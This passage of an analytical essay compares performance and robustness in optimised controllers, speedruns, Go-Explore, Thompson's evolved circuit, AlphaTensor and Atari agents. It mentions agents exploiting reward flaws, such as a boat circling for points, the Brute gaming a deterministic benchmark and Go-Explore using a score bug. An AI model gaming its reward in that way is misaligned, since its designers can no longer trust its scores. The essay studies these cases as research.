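Of the five controllers, the one with the best performance ranks fourth in robustness, and the most robust one ranks third in performance. The performance scores all lie within about 0.1 of each other, while the robustness scores run from 0.089 to 0.861, so someone who saw only the performance scores would not know how much the controllers differ in robustness.

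The controller that replans constantly most resembles the two-second move. It gets the arm upright in 1.47 s, while the others need about 4 s, and it reaches the highest peak torque of the five, 6 N m. In tests of velocity noise, torque noise or delay, it succeeded in 4.8 percent of cases, or one setting in 21, presumably the one with no disturbance.

The top performer is fragile for a different reason. It scored 0.031 higher than the time-varying LQR controller, almost entirely because its peak torque was 3 N m rather than 5 N m. It was slightly slower. Both controllers follow a swing-up from the same kind of planner, so the top performer's lower torque most likely comes from correcting errors more gently. The performance score rewards gentle correction because an undisturbed simulation has almost no errors to correct. The top performer also succeeded at one of the 21 delay settings, while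 the LQR controller succeeded at 16.

All five controllers swing the arm up by building energy and then balance it, as intended, and DFKI presents them as reference methods. A tester who rejected the two least robust ones as exploits would be wrong about both. However, only some of the good controllers in this small group were very fragile, so the table doesn't show that performing well requires fragility. The time-varying LQR controller gives up 0.031 in performance and is the most robust of the five, while the energy-based one does comparatively badly on both performance and robustness.

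### When the two forms of the test disagree

DFKI has also run the pendulum as a competition, with tests on real hardware. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues, 2026) describes the second edition, held at a 2024 robotics conference. Four teams reached the final, all using reinforcement learning. The robustness score now included a sixth disturbance, random pushes to the motors. On the real machine, each controller had ten attempts of ten seconds, with unknown pushes at random moments. These are the results for the acrobot.

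| Controller | Simulated performance | Simulated robustness | Hardware score | Successful swing-ups on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HistorySAC | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 1 of 10 |
| AR-EAPO | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 8 of 10 |
| EvolSAC | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| MC-PILCO | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 10 of 10 |

The hardware score weights its penalties differently from the simulated one, so scores can be compared only within a column. In the acrobot simulation, the performance and robustness rankings are identical, which is evidence against any simple rule that better performance reduces robustness. On the pendubot the two rankings differ a little, with HistorySAC first in performance and third in robustness. The ranking on the real acrobot was very different from the simulated ones. The controller that was worst in both simulated columns won, and the one that was best in both succeeded once.

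Wiebe and colleagues attribute the winner's results to how it learns. MC-PILCO builds a statistical model of the pendulum from recorded motion and then optimises a policy against that model. In the simulation phase, it learned only from the undisturbed simulated pendulum, so its model was unreliable once the robustness test changed the arm's parameters, and the policy failed very often. For the hardware phase, the team retrained it on recordings from the real machine. That machine stayed the same, so the learned model was accurate and the policy worked every time. Because this was a different policy, its success doesn't show that the simulated one was robust. It does fit Doyle's lesson that a policy optimised closely against a model performs well where the model is accurate.

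Perturbation and transfer are supposed to test for the same thing, but here they disagree. A team relying on perturbation would reject MC-PILCO and keep EvolSAC, while a team relying on transfer would do the opposite. Both methods aim at a proper swing-up, so at least one of the rejections is not evidence of cheating. EvolSAC is a less clean counterexample than the table suggests, though, because errors in the simulator could have inflated its simulated score. Its acrobot policy never worked on a physical machine, and Wiebe and colleagues attribute this to the gap between simulation and reality without saying which part of the gap was responsible.

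The teams' tuning shows the trade-off more directly than the rankings do. The EvolSAC team found that the choice of maximum torque was crucial, because high limits made the system unstable and lower ones gave more robust policies. Lower limits leave torque in reserve, like the reserve of force in the one-metre move. The team then used an evolutionary search to tune the policy towards the competition's performance formula, which raised performance and lowered the robustness scores only slightly.

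AR-EAPO rewards the policy for its average score plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. A number called the temperature sets the size of the bonus, and Wiebe and colleagues describe it as controlling the balance between task performance and robustness. A policy that has to succeed while its own actions vary can't depend on a switch at exactly the right millisecond. The bonus also keeps the simulated arm from resting at the top, so the policy practises swinging up from many positions.

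### Hardware that works until someone pushes it

Later editions stopped giving separate marks. In DFKI's *ICRA 2025 Acrobot Real System Results* (2025), the score is the share of a 60-second run that the real arm spends upright while the organisers knock it into new positions at random times. A controller that replans at every step had the highest average score, 0.755, although a different controller of that type had come last in the simulated robustness table.

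For the fourth edition, in August 2026, DFKI dropped the simulation stage. Teams developed their controllers on small real pendulums that they operated over the internet. According to DFKI's *Benchmarking Global Swing-Up Policies on CloudPendulum Hardware* (2026), the organisers had planned to give the finalists a pendulum with different masses or link lengths, but withdrew the plan after seeing how hard the teams found the task in the qualifying stage.

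The winning controller is the best counterexample from the competition because it worked on a physical machine first. In *Real-Time Nonlinear MPC via Sequential Quadratic Programming with Structure-Exploiting ADMM*, Karydakis and Chatzilygeroudis (2026) measured the pendulum's parameters and wrote a controller that replans the whole motion more than 100 times a second. On the pendubot, they capped the torque at 0.1 N m and the joint speeds at 20 rad/s so that the arm would seldom exceed the competition's limits of 0.15 N m and 40 rad/s.

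In the designers' own trials, all ten undisturbed swing-ups succeeded on both the pendubot and the acrobot. They then applied a random torque to the driven joint for a tenth of a second while the arm was balancing, and counted a run as a success if the arm recovered and stayed upright for at least five seconds. The pendubot recovered in all ten runs and the acrobot in seven. Because the pushes were random, some may have been harder to recover from than others, so the three failures don't prove that a better controller would have saved those runs. They do show that a legitimate strategy can fail under perturbation, since the designers endorsed the strategy, it had worked on the real machine, and the push left the goal unchanged.

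The acrobot version also depends on a very small force. Its shoulder joint is supposed to be passive, but Karydakis and Chatzilygeroudis let the shoulder motor apply up to 0.005 N m to cancel friction, and they say they can't yet get reliable results without this compensation. They measured the friction at about 0.003 N m, less than four percent of the torque they allowed the elbow.

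## Strategies that depend on exact timing or on one machine

The acrobot's controller measures the arm many times a second and corrects for pushes. Some successful strategies can't do this because they are fixed lists of actions, or designs that fit one machine so closely that they work less well on the next. They make good test cases because people can often trace exactly why they fail.

### Speedruns that fall out of step

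A speedrun is an attempt to finish a video game as fast as possible. The author of a tool-assisted speedrun plays on an emulator, a program that imitates a games console, and can slow the game down, save its state and redo any moment until it goes well. The result is a file, called a movie, that lists the buttons to press in each frame, at about sixty frames a second. Linux Journal's *Meet TASBot, a Linux-Powered Robot Playing Video Games for Charity* describes an early example from 2003, Morimoto's 11-minute completion of Super Mario Bros. 3. Casual viewers of the blurry video could hardly tell it came from an emulator.

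Here the emulator is the simulator and the console is the real machine. Enthusiasts build devices that plug into a console's controller port and replay the recorded button presses, and they call a successful replay "console verification". The game's code and the inputs stay the same, so this is an unusually clean transfer from simulator to hardware.

Many replays fail anyway because the inputs and the game drift apart, which players call a desync. For example, the character may jump a moment too late and fall into a pit. One common cause is the lag frame, a frame in which the game has too much to compute and skips its usual reading of the controller. An emulator with slightly wrong timing can produce a lag frame where the console has none, and every later input then arrives at the wrong moment.

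Even a tiny timing error in an emulator can make a recording fail. In one run of Battletoads, a game for Nintendo's NES console, the emulator spent 514 processor cycles on memory transfers that should have taken 513. The extra cycles added up to one more lag frame in the menus, which changed the game's random numbers, and the recording went out of sync in the third level. When an emulator programmer corrected the timing, the run stayed in sync through that level.

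Another cause is uninitialised memory. When a console powers on, its memory holds arbitrary values, and a game that reads a location before writing to it can behave differently each time. In *Console De-Verified*, a forum thread on the speedrun website TASVideos, the emulator programmer Alyosha writes that this is not especially rare on the NES. The replay device can also cause failures. According to *Console Verification R & D*, another thread there, a console sometimes sends stray clock pulses while it reads the controller, so the device has to ignore new pulses for a few microseconds after each one it accepts. A contributor to the thread attributes Nintendo 64 failures mostly to inaccurate emulators and the way they handle lag.

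TASVideos distinguishes these failures from cheating in its rules. The site bans techniques that work only because of a bug in the emulator, but it accepts glitches in the game. An author may even choose an old release of a game because a later one fixed a useful glitch. An author who sets the console's starting memory by hand has to show that a real console can start that way. TASVideos doesn't require console verification, although it expects the gameplay to match a console's behaviour as closely as possible. If a published run relies on a known emulator bug, a slower run that avoids the bug replaces it.

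| What happened | Where the cause lies | How TASVideos treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Game glitch | In the game's own program | Accepts it, unless the category excludes it |
| Emulator bug | In the emulator alone | Rejects it |
| Replay out of step on a console | In timing, starting memory or the replay device | Can still accept the run |

On TASVideos, whether a game glitch counts as legitimate depends on the run's category. In "fastest completion", an author may corrupt the console's memory until it runs code the author chose. In "full completion", the player has to finish the levels and collect the items through actual play, and "glitchless" excludes every known glitch. For runs that aim at a high score, the site forbids infinite scoring loops that delay the end of the game, which would disqualify the boat that circled for points. TASVideos drew these distinctions by deciding what each category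 is for, which replaying a run cannot determine.

Replaying a run on real hardware can't reliably separate an emulator bug from a game glitch either. In *Published movies that rely on emulator errors*, one forum member suggested checking a doubtful run of the game Gods on a real Sega Genesis. Another, Patashu, answered that authors had made almost all of the site's Genesis runs on an inaccurate emulator, so the replay would probably desync before the suspicious moment. Even a desync during the glitch, he added, "wouldn't provide much information." The replay would fail there with either a real glitch or an emulator bug, so telling them apart requires finding out what the game and the emulator are each doing at that point.

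A successful replay on the console is much more informative than a failed one, because a trick that works there can't be an emulator bug. In *The rule for accuracy resync submissions (Split from 6023S)*, a site administrator calls console verification a huge accomplishment for the validity of these runs. TASVideos members therefore treat success on hardware as strong evidence and failure as weak evidence, at least when they know the emulator's timing is poor.

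They also try small repairs. A run of Sonic Advance needed only one added lag frame to play correctly on a console. If one frame of delay fixes a run, its route through the game was sound. Larger repairs are harder to interpret, because rewriting much of the input may produce a new run. In *Making and Resyncing TASes for Console Playback*, Alyosha reports withholding the "verified" label whenever a replay needs more than a few lag frames or a change in start-up time. The Rockman World games lack the label because Alyosha had to redo the manipulation of their random numbers. Alyosha calls withholding the label in these cases a personal practice and doubts that there is a standard.

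A recording can also fail because its author estimated one physical quantity badly. Bob's *Tool Assisted Speedrun Using Game Boy Interface* describes how the speedrunner MrWint prepared a run of Pokémon Crystal, a game that depends on the cartridge's real-time clock. MrWint made rough prototype runs and used each to improve the estimate of the clock, until the whole run played correctly on the original hardware. It was over an hour longer than any run that TASVideos had listed as verified on a console. The run was glitchless, so the earlier failures were not a sign that it relied on a glitch.

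### Go-Explore's recorded solutions

Around the same time, *Go-Explore* (2019) introduced an AI algorithm that produced the same kind of strategy. It was designed for games in which points are rare, above all Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where the player has to cross a maze of dangerous rooms. An agent that learns only from its score rarely gets started in that game, because it almost never scores.

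Go-Explore's first phase works much like the author of a tool-assisted speedrun:

1. It shrinks each game image to a coarse version, and treats all moments with the same coarse image as one place.
2. For each place, it stores a saved state of the emulator and the inputs that led there.
3. It picks a stored place, restores the saved state and tries random actions from there.
4. It stores any new place it reaches, and replaces an old route when it finds a better one.

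This phase outputs a list of inputs. On a deterministic version of Montezuma's Revenge, in which the same inputs always have the same effect, it averaged 57,439 points.

Such a list breaks when the environment sometimes repeats the previous action instead of taking the new one, a kind of randomness that Atari benchmarks now commonly include. If this happens with probability p at each step, and a wrong action is fatal at k steps of the route, the list succeeds with probability (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.25 and k = 20, that is 0.3 percent. The list stores only button presses, not the plan behind them, even though a plan such as tunnelling behind the wall in Breakout can survive a late press.

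The second phase, called robustification, trains a neural network to imitate the recordings while the game behaves randomly. The network sees the screen, so it can react when an action goes wrong. The resulting policies averaged a little over 43,000 points in the randomised game, about a quarter less than the recordings had scored without randomness. The two averages are not perfectly comparable, because the researchers excluded some recordings between the phases, but the policies evidently kept most of the score. This is good evidence that the routes were sound and that their fixed timing made them fragile.

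This check can give false alarms. In one experiment, training from a single recording failed, but training from ten succeeded. A researcher who had tried only one recording might have concluded that the route depended on a quirk of the deterministic game.

Go-Explore also found a real exploit, a bug in Montezuma's Revenge that inflates the score and is known to players as the "treasure room curse". Before the second phase, the researchers removed the recordings that used it, because they wanted progress through the levels. They had to identify the bug themselves, since replaying the recordings with random repeats would have ruined them whether or not they used it. The bug is part of the original game, so it counts as a game glitch by TASVideos' definition.

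*First return, then explore* (2020), a later account of the method, reports two faults in the Arcade Learning Environment, the software library through which researchers run Atari games. One fault penalized high scores, because the score display rolls over when it passes a million and the library treated this as a loss of a million points. No earlier agent had scored nearly enough to trigger the fault. Once the researchers had found it, they could establish that Go-Explore can substantially beat the human record of 1.2 million. In the notation used earlier, the error term e(π) was hugely negative for the best strategy, whereas people usually suspect it of making a simulated score too high.

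The other fault, which is absent from the original game, stopped the agent from advancing to the next level when it was on its last life. Losing a life carries no penalty, so a version of Go-Explore that trains a policy during exploration had learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return quickly to a room's entrance. It often reached the treasure room with no lives left and got stuck there. The researchers ended each episode at the first death, which avoided the fault without making the game easier. A tester who knew only that the agent stopped at the treasure room could have blamed its habit of dying on purpose, but that habit would not have blocked it in the original game.

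### Thompson's circuit

Emulators are never perfectly accurate, and a defender of the invariance test can blame many of these failures on that. But *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) described a search that used no simulator. Adrian Thompson, of the University of Sussex, evolved circuits on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose owner can change the connections between its cells. The algorithm loaded every candidate circuit onto the real chip and measured its performance there.

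The task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) recounts that evolution succeeded after thousands of generations, with a circuit that had no clock or external components. This is surprising because one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, while the chip's cells switch in billionths of a second. An engineer would normally use a clock to bridge that gap.

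The circuit occupied a block of ten by ten cells, and Thompson could fix many of them at a constant value without harming performance. Fixing a few others hurt performance, even though no path of connections linked them to the working part of the circuit. Those cells must have influenced the rest through something other than the designed wiring, perhaps the shared power supply or stray electrical coupling. The circuit worked in the part of the chip where it had evolved, but only within a limited range of temperatures.

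*Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports the same weakness in circuits that evolved on FPGAs to switch an output on and off at a chosen frequency. Their frequencies shifted with temperature and from one piece of silicon to another. The circuits met the target by aliasing, running at a multiple of the desired frequency that looked like the desired one because the output was sampled too slowly. That looks more like gaming the measurement than anything Thompson's circuit did. Both designs were sensitive to their surroundings, so sensitivity can't be what makes one of them a cheat.

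Thompson's circuit can be seen as an ingenious use of physics. The search measured real performance, so there was no simulator error to exploit, and the circuit did tell the tones apart. Engineers treat a chip's cells as on-off switches because this makes large designs manageable, but transistors do much more. Thompson credits the circuit's efficiency to the freedom he gave evolution to go beyond conventional design. His paper is a case study of what evolution does with that freedom, and for that purpose a circuit that uses everything the chip offers is a success.

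The opposing reading is that the circuit relies on an accident. The manufacturer guarantees that every cell on every chip of a given model will behave as a logic gate, but it guarantees nothing about faint influences between neighbouring cells. A circuit that depends on those influences may therefore work on one chip and fail on another with the same part number, and someone who installed it in a thousand telephones would soon see failures.

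Whether a circuit should rely on its chip's peculiarities depends on whether the designer wants a circuit for that chip or a design to copy onto many. Jakobi's distinction between real features and artefacts of the program doesn't settle this, because the peculiarities are real. A designer who wants copies could test each candidate on several chips at different temperatures, much as Jakobi varied the walls of his simulated maze, so that selection no longer favoured one chip's quirks. The resulting circuit might need more cells.

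Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer, has proposed accepting dependence on one machine in return for efficiency. In his proposal, called mortal computation, a network would learn to use the particular analogue properties of its hardware. Its learned settings would be useless on any other device and would be lost when its own device failed. Hinton expects this to save energy and make devices cheaper to manufacture, since no two would need to behave identically. To pass on what one device has learned, engineers would train another to imitate its outputs. Every good solution would fail a transfer test under this proposal, so the test could not be used to judge whether a solution was legitimate.

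### Matrix multiplication for one chip

Thompson's circuit is hard to judge because nobody fully understood it. Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor produced algorithms that people can check line by line, but they too depend on the machine they run on. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) used AlphaTensor to search for faster ways to multiply matrices, the tables of numbers that neural networks and much scientific computing rely on.

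The school method uses eight multiplications to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Using his method twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64. Each entry can itself be a large block of numbers, so saving one multiplication can save a lot of work.

AlphaTensor treats the search as a game. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the multiplication problem. Each move subtracts a simple component, which corresponds to one multiplication in the final algorithm, and the player tries to reduce the array to zero in as few moves as possible. Any sequence of moves that reaches zero is a provably correct algorithm. For the 4 × 4 problem in ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 distinct algorithms with 49 multiplications, which can still run at different speeds on a real chip.

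Fawzi and colleagues therefore added the measured running time to the reward. A finished algorithm earned a bonus λb, where λ sets the weight of the bonus and

b = (time for Strassen's method, applied twice) / (time for the new algorithm) − γ,

with γ a constant. They ran this search once on an Nvidia V100, a graphics processor (GPU), and once on Google's TPU v2, a chip for machine learning. The table shows how much faster than the standard method each algorithm multiplied matrices with 8,192 rows and columns.

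| Algorithm | On the V100 | On the TPU v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strassen's method, applied twice | 4.3% | 6.6% |
| AlphaTensor's algorithm for that chip | 8.5% | 10.3% |

When each tuned algorithm ran on the other chip, the gains were only 2.8 and 4.4 percent. Each lost roughly half to three quarters of its speed-up, and neither was noticeably faster than Strassen's method from 1969. The algorithms' speed depends on the chip, but they were still correct because the proof of their correctness doesn't.

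The dependence on hardware fairly clearly comes from how the compiler handles additions. The tuned algorithms use more additions than Strassen's, which should make them slower in theory, but XLA, the chip's compiler, can merge these additions efficiently with other operations. Another chip and its compiler may merge them less well. Less of the speedup is lost when only the matrix size changes. On the TPU, the algorithm tuned for size 8,192 was still 11.2 percent faster than the standard method at size 16,384, where an algorithm tuned for that size was 13.5 percent faster. DeepMind's *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* summarises the gains on the targeted hardware as 10 to 20 percent for large matrices, which is somewhat high for size 8,192.

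When the researchers timed one algorithm repeatedly against Strassen's method, its apparent advantage ranged from 4 to 11.6 percent, mainly because a GPU's clock speed changes as it runs. They corrected for this by timing the two methods one after the other and taking the median of several timing ratios. A tester who compared a single run on each of two machines could have mistaken this noise for a failure to transfer.

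Programmers have long regarded such dependence as normal. To multiply large matrices on a GPU, they divide the work into tiles that fit the chip's memories. *PEAK* (2025), which describes an AI assistant for this kind of programming, notes that the fastest arrangement depends on the hardware, the numerical precision and the size of the matrices. A bad match can cause far larger losses than AlphaTensor's. *A Few Fit Most* (2025) reports that the tuned default multiplication program in CLBlast, a widely available library, reaches less than 15 percent of the best possible performance on a Mali-G71 mobile GPU for some input sizes.

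When a program runs slowly on a new chip, the usual remedy is to tune it again. *Portable to Efficient* (2026) had chosen a tile size of 64 for one of its GPU programs by trying every option, but 16 for Apple's chips. When it tuned the program automatically for processors from several manufacturers, it found more room for improvement on those for which the program had not originally been optimised. The paper expected this and took it as a reason to automate the tuning. Researchers in this field don't treat a slow run on a new chip as evidence that the old settings were a trick.

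AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to AlphaTensor, provides a more borderline case. It uses language models to propose changes to a program and keeps those that score well. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applied it to software that computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. On a TPUv5e, one operation became 1.18 times faster through better scheduling and reuse of common values. Another became 1.31 times faster, mainly because splitting one array into two smaller ones triggered special optimisations in the XLA compiler. The researchers call this a compiler-specific "sweet spot" that engineers would have great difficulty finding by hand.

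A different compiler, or a later version of XLA, may not respond to the split in the same way, so the change could bring no benefit. That resembles the twitching creatures, but their speed existed only in a faulty calculation, whereas the TPU operation really did take 3,754 microseconds instead of 4,874. Even if a better compiler made the original program equally fast, the 1.31 speedup would still have been real when it was measured.

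### Which cases meet the three conditions

The four cases do unequally well on the three conditions for a genuine counterexample.

| Case | Endorsed on other grounds | Worked originally | Failed with the goal unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted speedrun that desyncs on a console | Yes | Yes, on an emulator | Yes |
| AlphaTensor's tuned algorithms | Yes | Yes, on a real chip | Yes, but only in part |
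| Go-Explore's recordings | Disputed | Yes, in the deterministic game | Yes |
| Thompson's circuit | Disputed | Yes, on a real chip | Disputed |

The speedruns meet all three. TASVideos sets the task and accepts runs without requiring a successful replay, and its members understand the glitches well enough to argue about their causes. The cases with uninitialised memory largely answer the objection that the real goal was always a run on a console, because a recording can play correctly on a console and then fail on the same console after it restarts. The objection has some support, since one contributor to the forum thread *Impossible TASes* recalls that the possibility of console verification was a basis of the site's rules from the beginning.

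AlphaTensor's algorithms also qualify, and they first succeeded on physical hardware. Their failure was mild, since they remained correct and slightly faster than the standard method. A test that treats any large loss of score as a sign of cheating would wrongly flag them, but one that flags only a complete collapse would not.

Go-Explore's recordings are contested because the researchers approved of them only as training material, not as finished players. Someone who thinks the task was to find a way through the maze can say that the first phase completed it, while someone who thinks the task was to produce a policy can say that it was only half done.

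Thompson's circuit is the least clearly legitimate of the four. Approving a strategy requires understanding how it works, and nobody could say exactly what the unconnected cells contributed. Moving the circuit to another part of the chip may also have changed the goal, depending on what Thompson wanted. The move is a fair test of a design meant to be copied, but a different task for a circuit meant to make the most of one patch of silicon.

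## The case that robustness is part of the task

Thompson's circuit told its two tones apart without cheating, but a telephone maker still couldn't use it, which is the main point for people who hold the third view of a failed test. They argue that a strategy meant for the real world has to tolerate variation, so one that breaks has failed at part of its task, even if it worked legitimately before. On this view, nobody needs to find out whether the drone's network relied on an error in its simulator, because real drones always differ from their models and the network had to fly a real one.

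### The Brute

Researchers who test learning algorithms on Atari games have developed this view in the most detail. The Arcade Learning Environment, the library on which Go-Explore ran, was originally deterministic. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) describe the Brute, an algorithm some of them had designed to exploit this determinism.

The Brute treats the whole history of a game so far, every action and screen, as its current state. It keeps a tree of the histories it has visited and the rewards that followed each action. Because nothing in the game is random, it needs to try an action only once to learn the result. It works backwards from the ends of the tree to find the most valuable branch, replays that branch, and occasionally takes a random action in search of a better one. In effect it memorises a list of button presses. Engineers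 call such a strategy open-loop, as opposed to a closed-loop strategy, which responds to what it observes.

This crude method can do well. Over 50 million frames of play in each of five games, it beat two established learning algorithms in Asterix and Space Invaders and lost to them in the other three. Machado and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison, under a different protocol, in which the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

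Their remedy, called sticky actions, adds randomness that breaks recordings like Go-Explore's. At each frame, the game repeats the player's previous action with probability 0.25, so a new action comes at least one frame late a quarter of the time and at least two frames late about 6 percent of the time. Agents usually choose an action for four frames at once, so the game ignores a choice completely only 0.4 percent of the time (0.25⁴). A player who watches the screen can correct for the delays, but a single repeated action can take the Brute to a screen outside its memorised branch, where its tree may hold nothing useful.

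The table gives average scores with and without sticky actions for the Brute and for DQN, a neural network that learns to play from the screen.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
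| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The other learning algorithm, which uses hand-designed features, lost between 1 and 19 percent. Machado and colleagues conclude that sticky actions substantially affected only the Brute.

Each algorithm in the table learned with sticky actions from the start, so the figures compare ways of learning and aren't strictly an invariance test, which would show what happens to a finished strategy. An experiment by Hausknecht and Stone (2015), which Machado and colleagues reproduce, comes closer to such a test. Players that had memorised their games did much worse under several kinds of mild randomness. Players trained with random disturbances scored lower in the deterministic games but held up better when the games became random.

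### How much variation to demand

Machado and colleagues wanted a disturbance that would not make the games harder for algorithms that didn't depend on determinism, so they rejected replacing the player's action with a random one. In Q*bert, for example, a single wrong hop can throw the character off the pyramid. With sticky actions, the player can let go of the joystick before landing near the edge and will most likely stay on. The researchers also rejected starting each game with a random number of idle frames, because methods like the Brute still did well and the delay made no difference in Freeway. A tester who used only idle frames might have judged the Brute robust.

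The justification for the probability of 0.25 is that it was the highest value at which human play-testers noticed no delay, according to *Environment Specifications*, the documentation from the Farama Foundation, which now maintains the library. If players can't feel the difference, it is hard to argue that the test has changed the task.

The documentation also says that sticky actions help separate research on optimising trajectories from research on robust controllers, "the latter often being the desired outcome". The word "often" leaves optimising a single trajectory as a legitimate aim. Benchmark designers have made different choices about sticky actions. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page lists two standard versions of each game, one with a repeat probability of 0.25 and an older one with a probability of zero, and calls the older one the most popular. EnvPool, another library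 for running these games, sets the probability to zero by default. MinAtar, a set of five miniature Atari games that *β-DQN* (2025) uses, repeats actions with probability 0.1. *STORI* (2025) classifies types of randomness and gives sticky actions as an example of one.

Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026) switched sticky actions off in *AtariBench* to remove randomness when comparing how well models that take in images and text play 20 Atari games. Each model had ten 30-second runs per game, which gave it little chance to memorise a route during the test, so the case for sticky actions is weaker there.

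Agents that tolerate late button presses may still fail when a game changes in other ways. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) took agents trained with sticky actions and tested them on altered versions of their games, most of them easier than the originals. They stopped the cars in Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, and made the opponent in Pong stand still after returning the ball. About 130 people, who had practised the originals for 10 to 15 minutes, did better on average in 13 of the 15 altered games. The agents did worse in most of them. Even IMPALA, which held up best among the algorithms that learn from the screen without a built-in notion of objects, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15.

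### Robustness in human movement

Human players can cope with change, and some control theorists argue that robust control describes human movement in general better than optimal control does. Optimal control, as in Doyle's 1978 example, minimises an average cost under one model. Robust control minimises the worst-case cost over a range of disturbances or models. A cyclist on a narrow, rocky trail cares little about the average distance from the middle of the path, because one large error can cause a crash.

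Part of the evidence is how the nervous system divides its work. If someone shakes a hand in front of their face, the lines on the palm blur at one or two shakes a second. If they hold the hand still and shake their head instead, the lines stay sharp at much higher speeds. The eyes follow a moving hand using vision, which takes more than 200 milliseconds to respond, but a reflex that takes about 10 milliseconds turns them to cancel the head's movement.

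The optic nerve has about a million thin, slow fibres, while the nerve that senses head movement has about 20,000 thick, fast ones. A model that minimises the worst-case error with a limited amount of nerve tissue predicts this arrangement, with speed for disturbances that arrive without warning and precision for those a person can see coming. The agreement is only qualitative. A model that minimised the average error would probably also favour speed where there is no warning, so the arrangement isn't clear evidence for robust control over optimal control.

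In *Human Steering Control Under Unpredictable Disturbances*, Liu, Cooke and colleagues (2026) had 22 people steer a vehicle on a moving platform that jolted them at random. When the road widened, the drivers kept the strategy they had used on the narrow road. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the drivers put robustness first. But the drivers also largely kept their strategy when a wide road narrowed, which looks as much like habit as caution.

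In *Different Control Strategies Drive Interlimb Differences in Performance and Adaptation*, people reached for targets while a force pushed their arm aside. The non-dominant arm used stronger corrections and a less accurate model of the force than the dominant arm, as a robust controller would. In *Mini-max feedback control as a computational theory of sensorimotor control*, Ueyama (2014) simulated reaching movements under uncertain dynamics and found that a controller that planned for the worst case was more stable than an optimal one. The simulation shows why planning for the worst case would help people, but not that they do it.

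Other results favour optimal control with a richer cost function. In *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty*, people who were penalised less for each correction made stronger corrections, as a controller that weighs effort against error would. People also tense opposing muscles together to stiffen a joint when they are unsure what forces to expect. *Co-contraction embodies uncertainty* reports that an optimal control model that includes this uncertainty predicts the stiffening, but the standard form of worst-case control doesn't.

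The third view is compatible with either account, since both describe people who allow for variation. If anything, it fits the second better, because there the tolerance comes from including uncertainty in the cost function, where Doyle's critics said it was missing. But both accounts describe how people move in an unpredictable world, and it doesn't follow that every task requires the same tolerance.

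### Dishonest strategies and inadequate ones

Suppose the designers can list the conditions D in which a strategy has to work and set the lowest result c they would accept. Policy π is adequate if J_d(π) ≥ c for every condition d in D, where J_d(π) is its average total reward under d. The third view establishes only that a policy that fails this test is inadequate for deployment. It doesn't establish whether the policy is an exploit, because the test doesn't depend on how π earns its reward.

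A strategy can therefore be honest and inadequate or, like the boat that circles for points, dishonest and robust.

Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) describe an honest strategy that proved inadequate in *Physical Atari*. They built a robot that watches an Atari game through a camera and moves a real joystick with small motors. The robot spent six hours learning each of six games. They tested each policy on the same robot and on a second, identically built one, and all six did worse on the second. The loss was largest in games that need precise timing. In Pong, the policy moved the paddle towards the ball on the new robot but kept narrowly missing it.

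In two games, Javed and colleagues let the agent keep learning on the second robot, and its performance improved. The game's score was already the right reward, and the policy needed only more practice with a slightly different machine. By contrast, fixing an exploit requires correcting the reward, for example by rewarding the boat for finishing the race. Training the boat in many kinds of water would make it better at circling, because that is what the reward encourages. A team that confuses the two problems may spend months making an exploit more reliable, or rewrite a reward that was already correct.

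The two repairs overlap when the flaw is in a simulator. Fixing the physics that let a robot slide on hooked legs, for example, corrects both the model and the specification. Sticky actions also change the environment but not the reward. A useful test is whether the designers would be content with the strategy if the conditions never changed. They would be content with the Pong policy on its first robot, but not with the boat's strategy.

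Whether the Brute's strategy is acceptable depends on the goal. It scores points by playing the game fairly, so it should satisfy someone who wants a high score in one fixed game. But the benchmark exists to measure general competence, and the Brute exploits it by scoring well without having any.

Blüml and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They note that an agent whose performance drops on a harder version of a game may have adapted badly rather than learned the wrong thing, so they made the games easier. They conclude that the agents had relied on shortcuts. In Pong, the known shortcut is to judge where the ball is partly from the opponent's paddle, which follows it closely. Testing on easier games rules out added difficulty as the cause of failure, but it doesn't quite rule out poor adaptation, because a network that has never faced a motionless opponent may fail for lack of practice.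 The shortcut did return the ball in the original game, so on the question above these agents are inadequate rather than dishonest. Someone who wanted an agent that understands Pong would judge them more harshly.

### Tasks that need little robustness

Some designers don't want a strategy that works everywhere. In a record attempt only the best try counts, so a player may prefer a fast route that usually fails. If that route succeeds 5 percent of the time, 50 independent tries give a 92 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A slower route that always works is useless if it can't beat the record. This player's c applies to the best of many results, so training for reliability would optimise the wrong thing.

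A one-off manoeuvre, such as a spacecraft's engine burn, is different because nobody can try it again. It needs a margin for what the engineers don't know about that occasion, such as the exact thrust. It doesn't need to work for another spacecraft, or for the same one a year later with less fuel, and testing it under those conditions would show only that it was designed for this occasion.

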